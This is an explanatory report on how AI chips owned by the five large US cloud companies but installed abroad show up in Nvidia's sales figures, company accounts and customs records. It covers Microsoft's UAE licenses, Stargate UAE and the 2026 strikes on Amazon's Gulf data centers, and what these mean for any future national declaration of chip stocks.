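# Counting the AI chips that US cloud companies own abroad

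## Why can a chip be American on paper and stand in another country?

Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle own most of the world's AI chips. All five have their head offices in the United States but also run data centers in other countries, so a chip can belong to an American company while operating in Europe, Asia or the Middle East. Such a chip is often listed under different countries in sales figures, company accounts and customs records. This would become a practical problem if governments agreed to limit or monitor AI and had to count each country's chips.

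An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor designed to perform in parallel the enormous numbers of multiplications and additions that AI requires. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), such as the H100. Google designs its own accelerators, tensor processing units (TPUs), and Amazon has a line called Trainium. Server makers often put eight chips in a server, and Nvidia's recent systems link 72 in one rack.

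The largest cloud and data-center companies are called hyperscalers. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) applies the term to exactly five US companies, the ones above. Its publisher, Epoch AI, is a research institute that estimates how much AI computing exists and who owns it. Four of the five are cloud companies, which rent out computing power over the internet. The fifth, Meta, has mostly kept its chips for its own products. Cloud companies sell computing by region, a named location with one or more data centers, and the customer chooses the region where a job will run.

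US companies put chips abroad for several reasons, one of which is to be closer to users. A signal in optical fiber covers roughly 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so a round trip between Oslo and a data center in Virginia takes about 60 milliseconds, not counting computing time. That delay hardly matters for training a model, which can run for weeks without a user, but it matters more for a voice assistant or for software that calls a model many times in a row. Some customers, such as hospitals and government offices, also want their data to stay in the country because of law or contract. Large sites also need a lot of electricity. If a new grid connection at home would take years, a company may build in a country with spare hydropower or gas and available land, even if few customers live nearby.

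### One server from order to installation

Suppose a US cloud company follows the usual steps to order a rack of Nvidia chips for a cloud region in Norway.

Nvidia, based in California, designs the chips, and other companies manufacture them. Nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, where factories join the processor to its memory, according to a Taiwanese news report, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that much of the hardware then goes first to server makers, such as Foxconn of Taiwan or Dell and Supermicro of the United States, rather than to the cloud company. Since late 2025, Nvidia has reported revenue by the country where its direct customer, the company that buys from Nvidia itself, has its head office. The sale therefore counts toward Taiwan if Foxconn is the direct customer, and toward the United States if Dell or the cloud company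 is, even if the chips are installed in Norway. About 20% of Nvidia's revenue in its last full fiscal year came from customers with head offices in Taiwan. Using purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales data, Nvidia estimated that 76% of the data-center part of that revenue was attributable to end customers in the United States and Europe.

If the server maker assembles and tests the rack in Taiwan and ships it from there, Taiwanese customs will record an export from Taiwan to Norway. If it did the final assembly in Mexico instead, Mexico would be the exporting country, but the rack's owner and destination would be the same. *Is Taiwan's AI engine on fire?* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that data-processing machines, the customs category that includes servers, made up 33.5% of Taiwan's $574.3 billion in exports in the first eight months of 2026. Published trade statistics of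 this sort list the product, its value and the partner country, but not the owner.

When a cloud company buys a rack of chips, the invoice may go to its head office in the United States or to a purchasing subsidiary elsewhere, such as in Ireland. The address on the invoice is the billing location. Whichever office pays, the cost of the rack appears under property and equipment in the American parent's consolidated accounts.

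A Norwegian subsidiary then brings the rack into the country. On the import declaration Norway is the destination and Taiwan the origin, and the importer is a Norwegian company, whose name may or may not resemble that of its ultimate parent (the company at the top of the ownership chain). A case outside the five companies gives an idea of what such records look like. Shipping records that Reuters reviewed, as The Straits Times' *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer* relates, had the Indonesian subsidiary of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, importing Nvidia hardware between 2024 and 2026. One supplier was a unit of Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker. The same article has an example of a trail that stops too early. In November 2026 Gigabyte traced the serial numbers of AI servers that had reportedly turned up in Shanghai to its own shipments to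 a Malaysian customer a year before. Gigabyte said it did not know how the machines had got to China. (It would not say whether Megaspeed was a customer, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.)

Finally, technicians install the rack in a data center outside, say, Oslo. The cloud company may own the building or rent space and power from a landlord, which is called colocation. From then on the chips are in Norway, and the cloud company's equipment records should list them there. The people who use the chips may be anywhere. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest users of AI computing, mostly rent the hardware they run on from cloud companies and own very little of it, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

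Nvidia books revenue when it delivers chips to the direct customer. Assembly and shipping follow, and installation can take weeks or months more, as Epoch AI's *FAQ* notes. On any given day, then, some chips that Nvidia has already sold are in a factory or on a plane, and a count by country needs a rule for how to treat them.

### What a national declaration would be

In a national declaration of AI chips, a state would formally report, under an international agreement, the chips it holds on a certain date. The declaration would need to give at least the number of each model, and to be useful to inspectors it would also need to list the sites and owners. Nuclear safeguards already work this way. A state files an initial report on its nuclear material and then reports changes, and inspectors compare its records with what they find.

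For chips the bookkeeping would be:

expected stock = starting count + chips made or imported − chips exported or scrapped

An error in the starting count carries over into every later total. For example, a state might declare 1,000,000 chips when it has 1,100,000. Over the next year it imports 400,000, exports 50,000 and scraps 50,000, and reports all of this correctly. Its records now show 1,300,000 chips, but it has 1,400,000. Inspectors who visit every declared site will find 1,300,000 chips, and their counts will keep matching the records in later years because the other 100,000 were never recorded. If the starting count is too high, inspectors will find too few chips each time, and an honest state will have to explain the loss of chips it never had.

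Omissions from chip records do less lasting harm than omissions from plutonium records, because chips wear out and newer models overtake them. If the later records were good, an omission of fixed size would shrink as a share of the total within a few years. But the parties would be deciding whether to trust each other during those early years.

The rack in Norway could cause such an error without any cheating. Norway might declare it because it stands on Norwegian soil, and the United States might declare it because an American company owns it, which would make the world total one rack too high. Or each government might leave it to the other, so that neither counts it. Before anyone filed a declaration, an agreement would have to settle whether chips are counted by territory, owner or user.

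### How much computing the five companies own

The number of chips is a poor measure of computing power because a new accelerator can do several times the work of an old one. Epoch AI therefore converts chips into H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of an Nvidia H100, then multiplying by the number of chips. For chips that do not support 8-bit arithmetic, it uses the 16-bit figure. The seventh-generation TPU performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is rough because memory and bandwidth also matter, especially when a finished model is answering users. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity for answering users grew 4.6-fold while its capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold.

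By this measure the five companies held 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024, Epoch AI estimates. The total covers the computing power of the Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei chips in its ownership data, which begin in 2022. Most other published shares come from the same data. The announcement of April 6, 2026 gives "over 70%", and an Epoch AI newsletter rounds the share down to about two-thirds, up from about 60% at the start of 2024. The figure of around 60% in the *Methodology* is the five companies' share of Nvidia computing alone, which is lower because it excludes Google's and Amazon's own chips. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) put the five at "more than 60%" of all AI computing, but its figures for the individual companies add up to roughly 14 million H100-equivalents. That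 is also 71% of the world total of about 20 million in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

| Company | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Share of 20 million | Main chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million | 25% | own TPUs, some Nvidia |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | 17% | Nvidia, some AMD |
| Amazon | about 2.5 million | 13% | Nvidia, own Trainium |
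| Meta | about 2.3 million | 11% | Nvidia, some AMD |
| Oracle | just over 1 million | 5% | mostly Nvidia |

Epoch AI estimates how many chips each company owns by converting the chip vendors' revenue into a number of chips at average prices, then dividing those chips among owners. For Nvidia, it relies mainly on the company's statement that its largest cloud customers account for around half of its data-center revenue. It splits that half using financial analysts' estimates, which gave Microsoft about 21% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in 2024, Meta 11%, and Amazon and Google 8% each. Epoch AI checked these shares against what the companies spend on buildings and equipment, and raised Meta's to about 13% for 2025 because Meta's spending had grown so fast. It also allowed for the 5 to 10% discount that the biggest buyers get, which gives them 3 to 6% more chips for the same money. Each company's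 estimate is a range, and the midpoints in the table could be off by a good margin. Oracle's share before 2025 is the least certain of the five, since few analysts had followed it.

The 20 million figure also counts chips sold. If chips take three months to go from sale to operation, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. If they take six months, about 12 million were. The stock has since grown a great deal. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports Epoch AI's July 2026 tally of more than 60 large sites, some still under construction, with a combined total of about 12 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI computing. These figures imply a world total of around 44 million.

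Google's and Amazon's own chips are harder to trace than Nvidia's. Google pays Broadcom, its partner in designing TPUs, to supply them, and spent about $12 billion to $13 billion on the chips in 2025. Google then puts them in its own data centers instead of selling them. Amazon also keeps its Trainium chips for its own data centers. Google's TPUs amount to almost 4 million H100-equivalents, close to a fifth of the world total, but they don't appear in Nvidia's sales by country, whichever way Nvidia reports those sales. Outside companies are starting to buy TPUs. Anthropic ordered $21 billion of seventh-generation TPUs directly from Broadcom in late 2025 and early 2026, and Epoch AI expects it to own 10 to 20% of the TPUs made in 2026. Microsoft and Meta also have their own chips, but in far smaller numbers, and Epoch AI leaves them out.

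Epoch AI's ownership data doesn't cover which countries the chips are in, so this method can't locate them. Epoch says that building AI data centers abroad is "fairly common for the US hyperscalers". Even a modest share abroad would be large by other countries' standards. If a tenth of what the five companies owned at the end of 2025 was outside the United States, that would be 1.4 million H100-equivalents, or 7% of the world total. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips.

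Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarizes a separate estimate, based on customs records, of where the chips are located. It puts 72% of the AI computing added since 2022 in the United States. This is close to the five companies' 71% only by coincidence. The customs figure includes chips in the United States regardless of owner, such as those of smaller cloud companies and xAI, and excludes any that Microsoft or Google has installed in Europe or the Gulf.

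## What do Nvidia's sales figures by country measure?

Nvidia publishes its revenue by country every quarter. Since late 2025 it has assigned revenue to the country of the customer's head office, and before that it used the billing location. Neither method depends on where the chips end up.

Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January and takes the number of the calendar year in which it ends, so fiscal 2026 ran from January 27, 2025 to January 25, 2026. The annual report for that year, Nvidia's *Form 10-K* (2026), gives revenue on the headquarters basis for three years:

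| Head office of the customer | Fiscal 2024 ($bn) | Fiscal 2025 ($bn) | Fiscal 2026 ($bn) | Share of fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 31.5 | 77.5 | 149.6 | 69% |
| Taiwan | 14.9 | 23.6 | 42.3 | 20% |
| China, including Hong Kong | 12.3 | 25.0 | 19.7 | 9% |
| All other countries | 2.1 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 2% |
| Total | 60.9 | 130.5 | 215.9 | 100% |

The "other" line covers companies in Europe, Japan, the Gulf, Southeast Asia and every remaining country. They account for $4.3 billion of Nvidia's $215.9 billion in revenue, or 2%. The customs-based estimate that Epoch AI summarizes puts about 28% of the AI computing added since 2022 outside the United States. Some of that is in China, but probably not enough to explain the gap. The line understates the share of chips these places received because when an American or Chinese company installs chips in Europe or Malaysia, the revenue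 counts toward the United States or China. Also, when a European or Gulf company buys its servers from Dell or Foxconn, Nvidia's direct customer is the server maker, so the revenue counts toward the server maker's country.

In *Segment Information*, the note that accompanies the table, Nvidia attributes the growth of the US line mainly to higher "U.S.-based" demand for its computing and networking products. The term refers to the location of the customers' head offices, but it is easy to misread as the location of their data centers.

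### The change of basis in late 2025

Starting with its accounts for the third quarter of fiscal 2026, which ended on October 26, 2025, Nvidia reported revenue by the location of customers' head offices instead of their billing locations. It explained that the billing location often reflected where a customer centralized its invoicing, "even though our products were almost always shipped elsewhere". Nvidia believed that head offices would give a better picture of where its revenue comes from, and it restated the earlier periods to match. It also warned that the end customer and the shipping location may differ from the head office location.

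An invented quarter shows what the change does. Suppose Nvidia makes four sales worth $12 billion in total:

| Sale | Value | Billing location | Head office of direct customer | Where the chips go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To a US cloud company, through its Singapore purchasing office | $6bn | Singapore | United States | United States |
| To a US cloud company, through its Irish subsidiary | $2bn | Ireland | United States | Norway |
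| To a Taiwanese server maker filling a US cloud company's order | $3bn | Taiwan | Taiwan | United Arab Emirates |
| To a Chinese internet company, through its Singapore subsidiary | $1bn | Singapore | China | Malaysia |

On the old basis, Nvidia would report $7 billion for Singapore, $3 billion for Taiwan and $2 billion for Ireland. On the new basis, it would report the same sales as $8 billion for the United States, $3 billion for Taiwan and $1 billion for China. The new figures better reflect who owns the chips, since American companies own $11 billion worth and the Chinese company owns the rest. They are no better at showing where the chips are, because Norway, the Emirates and Malaysia receive half of the hardware by value and do not appear on either basis.

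Nvidia's reported figures changed most visibly for Singapore. Its prime minister has contrasted the 22% of Nvidia's revenue once reported under Singapore with the roughly 1% of Nvidia's chips in use there. The recast annual figures no longer list Singapore separately. They count it under "other" with most of the world, and that whole category was 3.5% of revenue in fiscal 2024, 3.3% in fiscal 2025 and 2% in fiscal 2026. Even if Singaporean companies had made every purchase in that category, the change of basis must have moved more than 18 of the 22 percentage points to the United States, Taiwan or China.

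Anyone who used the old table to estimate how many chips were in Singapore would have overestimated the number about twentyfold. Unlike the new table, the old one showed that a lot of buying went through Singapore offices, which might be useful to an investigator tracing resold chips.

A newspaper column on Nvidia's November 2026 results, condensed in HeadTopics' *Nvidia Q3 Sales Hit $115.8B as Huang Scandal Triggers US Chip Policy*, gave a larger figure for Singapore. It put the sales of Nvidia's Singapore subsidiary at more than $100 billion "last year", approaching half of the company's revenue. The column does not identify the accounts behind the figure, so it deserves caution. If it is right, it assigns sales to countries in yet another way, by the location of the Nvidia unit that makes the sale. A Singapore subsidiary could book a sale to a customer that has its invoice address in Ireland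 and its data center in Ohio.

Nvidia recast its annual figures only back to fiscal 2024, so sales from earlier years remain on the billing basis. This is a minor gap for an estimate of today's stock, because Nvidia's data-center revenue quadrupled from $47.5 billion in fiscal 2024 to $193.7 billion in fiscal 2026, and so most of the computing power in use is recent.

### Server makers in the Taiwan line

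Nvidia's sales figure for Taiwan is large because many of its direct customers there build machines for someone else, not because Taiwanese companies own a fifth of the world's new Nvidia chips. Nvidia's direct customers include distributors, graphics card makers, companies such as Dell that sell servers under their own brand, and contract manufacturers such as Foxconn that build servers to a cloud company's design. Cloud companies and AI developers also buy directly. Nvidia calls buyers further down the chain indirect customers, and the same cloud company can be a direct customer for one order and an indirect customer for the next.

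Nvidia's estimate that 76% of sales went to end customers based in the United States and Europe appears in a footnote to the Taiwan line. If that percentage held for the whole line, about $32 billion of the $42.3 billion would come from American and European companies. The remaining $10 billion would come from companies based elsewhere, including Taiwan, and would be more than twice the entire "other" line. This calculation is rough because the Taiwan line also includes graphics cards for gaming, which the footnote leaves out.

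The percentage also varies by quarter. Nvidia put it at 86% for the third quarter of fiscal 2026 alone. If data-center products made up a steady share of Taiwanese sales through the year, the other three quarters must have averaged about 71%, so a correction taken from one quarter could be off by 15 percentage points in another. "Based in" again refers to companies, so the footnote does not show where the chips are either. A rack that Foxconn builds for Microsoft's data center in Abu Dhabi counts toward the 76%. The footnote also combines the United States and Europe, so it cannot separate American owners from European ones.

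The first half of fiscal 2027 shows how far the table can move for reasons that have little to do with who ends up with the chips. Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter to July 26, 2026 gives figures for that quarter and for the half-year, and subtracting one from the other yields the quarter before:

| | Quarter to April 2026 ($bn) | Quarter to July 2026 ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 63.8 | 60.1 |
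| Taiwan | 12.0 | 27.0 |
| China, including Hong Kong | 4.6 | 7.9 |
| All other countries | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Total revenue | 81.6 | 96.2 |
| *of which data-center sales to hyperscale customers* | 43.1 | 48.7 |

In three months the US line fell by 6% and the Taiwan line more than doubled. The fall in the US line does not show that American companies had begun to cut back, because sales to the hyperscale group, which Nvidia reports separately and which the big American cloud companies dominate, rose by 13%. The most likely explanation is that more orders went through Taiwanese server makers instead of American ones or the cloud companies' own purchasing departments. Some of the Taiwan increase may also have come from those server makers' Asian customers. Nvidia's segment note for July gives no estimate of end customers like the earlier 76% and 86%, so the figures don't show how much each contributed.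 The note is more exact about how it assigns sales to countries, using the headquarters of "direct customers" where the annual report had only "customers".

Nvidia's US sales figure, in turn, includes chips bought for foreign customers, and Nvidia offers no correction for this. Dell and Supermicro are American companies with customers all over the world, and every Nvidia chip they buy for a server counts as a US sale, even if they sell the server to a German car maker or a Gulf sovereign fund. The US figure therefore leaves out American orders placed through Taiwan and includes foreign orders placed through American server makers. The two errors partly cancel out, but nobody outside these companies knows by how much.

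The China line is also hard to interpret. In the July quarter it was $7.9 billion, while Nvidia's worldwide sales of everything other than data-center products were $7.2 billion. Even if Chinese companies had bought all of those products, at least $0.7 billion of the line would have to be data-center equipment. That equipment may be networking gear or chips sold into China under license, or hardware that Chinese companies put in data centers in Southeast Asia, which the table would also count under China.

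### A few large buyers

Nvidia also discloses how much of its revenue comes from its largest direct customers, without naming them. In fiscal 2026 one accounted for 22% of revenue and another for 14%. The largest spent about $47 billion, more than the table by country shows for Taiwan, so its head office must be in the United States. The second spent about $30 billion. The China and "other" lines are both smaller than that, so its head office is in either the United States or Taiwan.

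The same arithmetic works for the first half of fiscal 2027, when three direct customers accounted for 16%, 15% and 13% of revenue. Taiwan's share was 22%, less than any two of them combined, so at least two were American. The shares don't show whether those two are cloud companies or server makers. Libnanews' *Nvidia* (2026), a news article on the following quarter, cautions against assuming that the three largest direct buyers, then at 14%, 11% and 11%, are the three largest final operators. Different operators may buy through the same intermediary, and the location of a buyer's head office does not reveal where the chips are installed.

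Following one buyer through time is also difficult, because Nvidia warns that the customers it lists may differ between periods. In the half-year to July 2026, three direct customers each accounted for more than 10% of revenue, but only one did in the July quarter. At least two of the three must therefore have made up a larger share of revenue in the first quarter than in the second, which fits with orders moving from one route to another.

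In the third quarter of fiscal 2026, four direct customers together made up 61% of Nvidia's revenue. This concentration could help a government that wanted to find out where the chips went. If some of these customers are server makers, their order records should include the buyer and delivery address of each server, neither of which is in Nvidia's published accounts.

### The hyperscaler share

Nvidia's figure for sales to hyperscalers comes closer to measuring ownership. In its *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2026 Results*, Nvidia reported that hyperscalers were its largest customer category that quarter, at "slightly over 50%" of data-center revenue. That revenue was $62.3 billion, so hyperscalers accounted for a little over $31 billion in three months.

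Nvidia has reported "Hyperscale" revenue separately since the first quarter of fiscal 2027. In the July quarter it was $48.7 billion, or 55% of the $89.0 billion in data-center revenue. For the quarter to October 25, 2026, Nvidia reported $107.6 billion in data-center revenue out of a total of $115.8 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) puts Hyperscale revenue for that quarter at $60.1 billion, or 56% of data-center revenue.

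The new line does not seem to cover the same companies as Kress's earlier statement. In the restated figures that Libnanews reproduces, hyperscale sales were $35.1 billion in the quarter to October 2025. Kress's "slightly over 50%" would put the next quarter at about $31 billion to $32 billion, roughly a tenth lower, yet she reported in her commentary that hyperscaler revenue rose that quarter. Both can be true only if the newer category is wider. Nvidia has since changed the group's membership at least once. In the July quarter it added a company because that company's business model had changed, and it restated the earlier figures. The segment note does not name that company or any other member.

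The hyperscale line may include companies other than Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle. Treating the whole line as these five companies' purchases therefore gives an upper estimate of their share of Nvidia's data-center sales, provided that all five are in it. A longer series that joined the old statements to the new line would show a jump that did not happen.

### What the figures can and cannot yield

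With these corrections, Nvidia's figures can be used to divide revenue roughly by the owner's nationality. For fiscal 2026, adding 76% of the Taiwan line to the US line gives about $182 billion, or 84% of revenue, for companies based in the United States and Europe. China accounts for 9%, and the remaining 7% is split between the other line and the rest of the Taiwan line. The 84% share is probably somewhat high because the calculation counts everything American server makers buy as going to American or European owners.

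The unadjusted US share was 62% in the July quarter of 2026, down from 78% the quarter before. Counting 71% to 86% of the Taiwan line as US sales raises the July share to 82–87% and the previous quarter's to 89–91%. This removes most of the apparent fall, so the large loss of US share in the raw figures probably did not occur.

Converting these sales figures into chip counts adds more uncertainty. The table by country covers all of Nvidia's revenue, and about a tenth of it in fiscal 2026 came from gaming, professional graphics, cars and other products outside the data center. Networking equipment made up 16% of data-center revenue. Chip models also differ in price and performance, so an estimate like Epoch AI's has to assume average prices.

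No statistical method can recover a count of chips by territory from Nvidia's published figures, because those figures don't depend on where customers install the chips. Suppose a US cloud company received $5 billion of racks in fiscal 2026. The US line would be $149.6 billion whether the company installed them all in Texas or all in Abu Dhabi, and the footnote and customer shares would be the same too.

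The table's figure for a country is not even a minimum for the chips located there, because a company based in Japan may have built its data center in Malaysia. Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary, for example, imported some of its hardware from a unit of Gigabyte. If Gigabyte bought those chips directly from Nvidia, Nvidia's current method would assign them to Taiwan, though the importing company was Indonesian and its parent Singaporean.

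The only table in Nvidia's segment note that is organized by physical location covers Nvidia's own property and equipment. Of $10.4 billion at the end of fiscal 2026, $5.1 billion was in the United States, $3.2 billion in Taiwan and $1.5 billion in Israel. Nvidia must also know something about where its products go, since it presumably compared invoices with shipping addresses to state that they were "almost always shipped elsewhere". Revenue by shipping address would be a better guide to location than anything Nvidia now publishes, although the first address for a rack that passes through a server maker is often a factory in Taiwan or Mexico.

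## Where have the five companies installed AI chips abroad?

Nvidia's accounts don't show which country a chip is installed in, so public information about chip locations comes mostly from what companies choose to announce. Most announcements of foreign sites give a sum of money or an amount of electrical power, but few give the number of chips.

Reported chip numbers are easy to misread. A chip counted in a press release may be running, licensed for export but still in a factory, or only planned for purchase in two years. A chip that newspapers describe as Microsoft capacity may belong to a smaller cloud company that rents it to Microsoft. A new cloud region may have no AI chips, because a region can open with only storage and ordinary processors.

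### Microsoft in the United Arab Emirates

The most detailed figures are for Microsoft in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Microsoft began its current expansion there in 2023, in partnership with G42, an AI company backed by Abu Dhabi. At the time, sending advanced Nvidia chips to the UAE required a license from the US Commerce Department, and Microsoft was one of the few companies to get one under the Biden administration. In November 2025 Microsoft reported that it had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 GPUs in the country, made up of A100s, H100s and H200s. The A100, released in 2020, preceded the H100, and the H200 is an H100 with more memory.

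Microsoft also disclosed a second set of licenses, which the Trump administration had approved in September 2025. They covered another 60,400 A100-equivalents in the form of GB300s, Nvidia systems that combine Blackwell Ultra GPUs with an Nvidia central processor. These chips were not yet in the UAE. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that they would ship "in a matter of months" and go into Microsoft's own data centers there, according to Middle East Online's *Microsoft announces $15.2 billion AI investments in UAE*. On that schedule, the chips would have arrived during 2026, but Smith's forecast doesn't confirm that they did.

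Almost immediately, the Abu Dhabi Media Office, a government press service, conflated installed and licensed chips. It described Microsoft's licenses as providing over 80,000 A100-class chips and named only the A100, H100 and H200. The total is about right (21,500 + 60,400 = 81,900), but nearly three-quarters of it was GB300s that had not shipped.

To compare these figures with Epoch AI's estimates, one has to convert them to H100-equivalents. Nvidia's specifications give the A100 a peak of 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second and the H100 a peak of 1,979 trillion, so:

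H100-equivalents = A100-equivalents × 624 ÷ 1,979 ≈ A100-equivalents × 0.315

By this formula the installed chips come to about 6,800 H100-equivalents and the licensed ones to about 19,000. The second figure is less certain, because Microsoft did not explain how many A100s it counted a GB300 as. Each GPU in a GB300 performs about 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, 8 times as many as an A100. But US export rules measure chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillion operations per second times the number of bits in each, at whichever precision gives the highest result. An A100 performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 624 × 8 = 4,992. A GB300 GPU scores highest in 4-bit arithmetic, with a TPP of about 15,000 × 4 = 60,000, or 12 times that of an A100. Since the figures come from export licenses, Microsoft may well have used TPP.

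| | A100-equivalents | H100-equivalents, if one GB300 GPU counts as 8 A100s | H100-equivalents, if it counts as 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed by November 2025 | 21,500 | 6,800 | 6,800 |
| Licensed in September 2025 | 60,400 | 19,000 | 12,700 |
| Total | 81,900 | 25,800 | 19,500 |

The licensed batch would be about 7,500 GPUs in the first case and 5,000 in the second. Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* (2025) reported that the licenses would nearly triple Microsoft's computing power in the country. Microsoft's A100 figures imply that it would rise to 3.8 times its old level. In 8-bit operations, shown in the last column, it would rise to 2.9 times, so the choice of unit may explain the gap. Semafor may instead have compared the new batch with the old one, since 60,400 is 2.8 times 21,500.

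The number of physical chips in the first batch is even less clear, because the total is given in A100-equivalents. Microsoft would have installed 21,500 chips if all were A100s, and about 6,800 if all were H100s and H200s. An inspector with a list of serial numbers would want to know how many of each chip there are.

Microsoft announced these figures together with a plan to spend $15.2 billion in the UAE between 2023 and 2029, and most headlines led with the money:

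| Microsoft's spending in the UAE | 2023 to 2025 ($bn) | 2026 to 2029 ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| Equity investment in G42 | 1.5 | – |
| Data centers and equipment | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| Local operating expenses and cost of goods sold | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Total | 7.3 | 7.9 |

About a third of the $4.6 billion was not for equipment or buildings, and most of the rest cannot have been spent on the chips that Microsoft had installed. Even at a generous $40,000 each, the 6,800 H100-equivalents would cost about $270 million, or 6% of the total. The remaining capital spending presumably paid for buildings, power equipment and ordinary cloud servers, and perhaps for GB300s ordered in advance. Dividing the $4.6 billion by $40,000 would give 115,000 H100-equivalents, 17 times what Microsoft reported. This is a good reason to distrust chip estimates based on investment pledges, which are all there is for many countries.

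Some of Microsoft's data centers abroad belong to other companies. Analysys Mason's *Accelerated investment in AI data centres in the GCC region* reports that Khazna Data Centers, a unit of G42, is to deliver the expansion that Microsoft announced in November 2025. The Emirati telecom company du is also developing a large data center with Microsoft as its main tenant, at a combined capital and operating cost of around 2 billion dirhams (about $545 million), according to Khaleej Times' *AI adoption and AI transformation creating very strong demand for cloud adoption* (2026). In a colocation arrangement like this, the landlord knows how much power the tenant draws but may never see an inventory of its chips.

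Microsoft's UAE figures may also be the last of this kind to be published. The quantities became public because Microsoft chose to describe its licenses, but since July 2026 a US rule has let eight American companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, equip their own sites in the UAE without a license, EnterpriseAM reports. The 81,900 A100-equivalents don't include any chips Microsoft has added under this rule.

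Elsewhere in the Gulf, Microsoft lists a cloud region in Qatar, completed buildings at three sites in Saudi Arabia and a planned region in Kuwait. In February Microsoft (2026) confirmed that customers could run work in the Saudi data centers from the fourth quarter of that year. In September it announced more than $10 billion of investment in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait by 2030, according to ServerNews' *К 2030 году Microsoft инвестирует в страны Персидского залива $10 млрд* (2026). Adding that sum to the $7.9 billion already promised to the UAE would probably count some of the money twice.

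### Amazon, Google and Oracle in the Gulf

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, has a region in Bahrain and one in the UAE. Each region is divided into availability zones, each made up of one or more data centers that should keep working if another zone fails. Amazon's public statements about the two regions cover services and outages but don't give the number or type of AI chips there.

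There is less evidence for Google. Khaleej Times' *Inside the UAE's $30 bn AI bet* (2026), a promotional article for a free zone, lists Google Cloud with AWS and Microsoft as having established infrastructure in the UAE, but it names no site. The Gulf cloud regions that Google opened in 2023 are in Doha, Qatar, and Dammam, Saudi Arabia. Either region could hold TPUs or Nvidia chips, or no significant number of either.

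Oracle's largest project in the region is Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi whose other partners are G42, OpenAI, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. The cluster is to be part of a campus with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. Analysys Mason expected the first 200 megawatts to operate in 2026 or 2027, and in June 2026 Khaleej Times expected the first phase to be complete by the third quarter. In late November The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* still described the whole campus as a planned project. OpenAI, which was to take a fifth of the campus, had not signed a lease by September, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*.

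Stargate UAE could greatly increase the UAE's total, depending on who owns its chips. Data centers for GB300 chips need roughly 2.2 kilowatts per GPU, judging by a British project of 50 megawatts for about 23,000 chips described in Orru's *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale U.K. data-center deal over power-supply issues*. At that ratio, the first 200 megawatts would have room for about 90,000 GPUs, or some 230,000 H100-equivalents, around ten times everything Microsoft had reported in the country. The published list of partners doesn't show who would own them. They would count toward the American total if Oracle buys them, but would be Emirati property if G42 buys them and Oracle operates them.

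### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

Iran attacked Amazon's Gulf sites in March 2026 in retaliation for American and Israeli strikes. Drones hit two data centers in the UAE, and another landed close enough to a facility in Bahrain to damage it, according to AWS's status page (reported in Fortune, 2026). AWS described structural damage, power loss and, in some places, water damage from putting out the fires. In April a second zone in AWS's Bahrain region was disrupted, and the whole region became unavailable.

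Six months later, AWS said it could not restore its Bahrain region or one of its three zones in the UAE, and was still trying to recover resources in the other two (Reuters, in Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain*, 2026). *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reports that customers permanently lost data in both countries. Most customers had already moved their work to other regions. AWS was replacing equipment in the UAE and promised an update on Bahrain in early 2027.

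AWS has not published how many servers it lost or whether any of them contained AI chips. Even if none did, the episode matters for a count by country because it shows that a country's stock can fall without a transaction that a seller would record. Suppose a company installs 10,000 chips in a region in 2025, a strike destroys 3,000 of them in 2026, and the company buys 3,000 replacements in 2027. After the strike, 7,000 chips remain, but cumulative sales are still 10,000. After the replacement, the region has 10,000 chips again, but cumulative sales are 13,000, so they still overstate the stock by 3,000.

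A national declaration would count the 3,000 chips as scrapped equipment, if somebody reported them. After a real attack, a dishonest state could also claim that chips it had moved elsewhere were destroyed. Inspectors could check such a claim only against serial numbers and whatever hardware remained in the rubble. An operator might also have an honest reason to move chips, such as when a damaged building lacks reliable power. Installing the surviving servers in another country would produce a customs record but no sale.

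### Malaysia and its neighbors

Public sources on Southeast Asia cover buildings and tenants. Malaysia had 55 operating data centers in November 2026 out of 117 approved projects, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants*. The investment minister put the combined maximum power demand of all 117 projects at about 23,500 megawatts, which The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* reports as if all of them already existed. More than half are not operating yet, so the figure is a poor measure of computing power in use.

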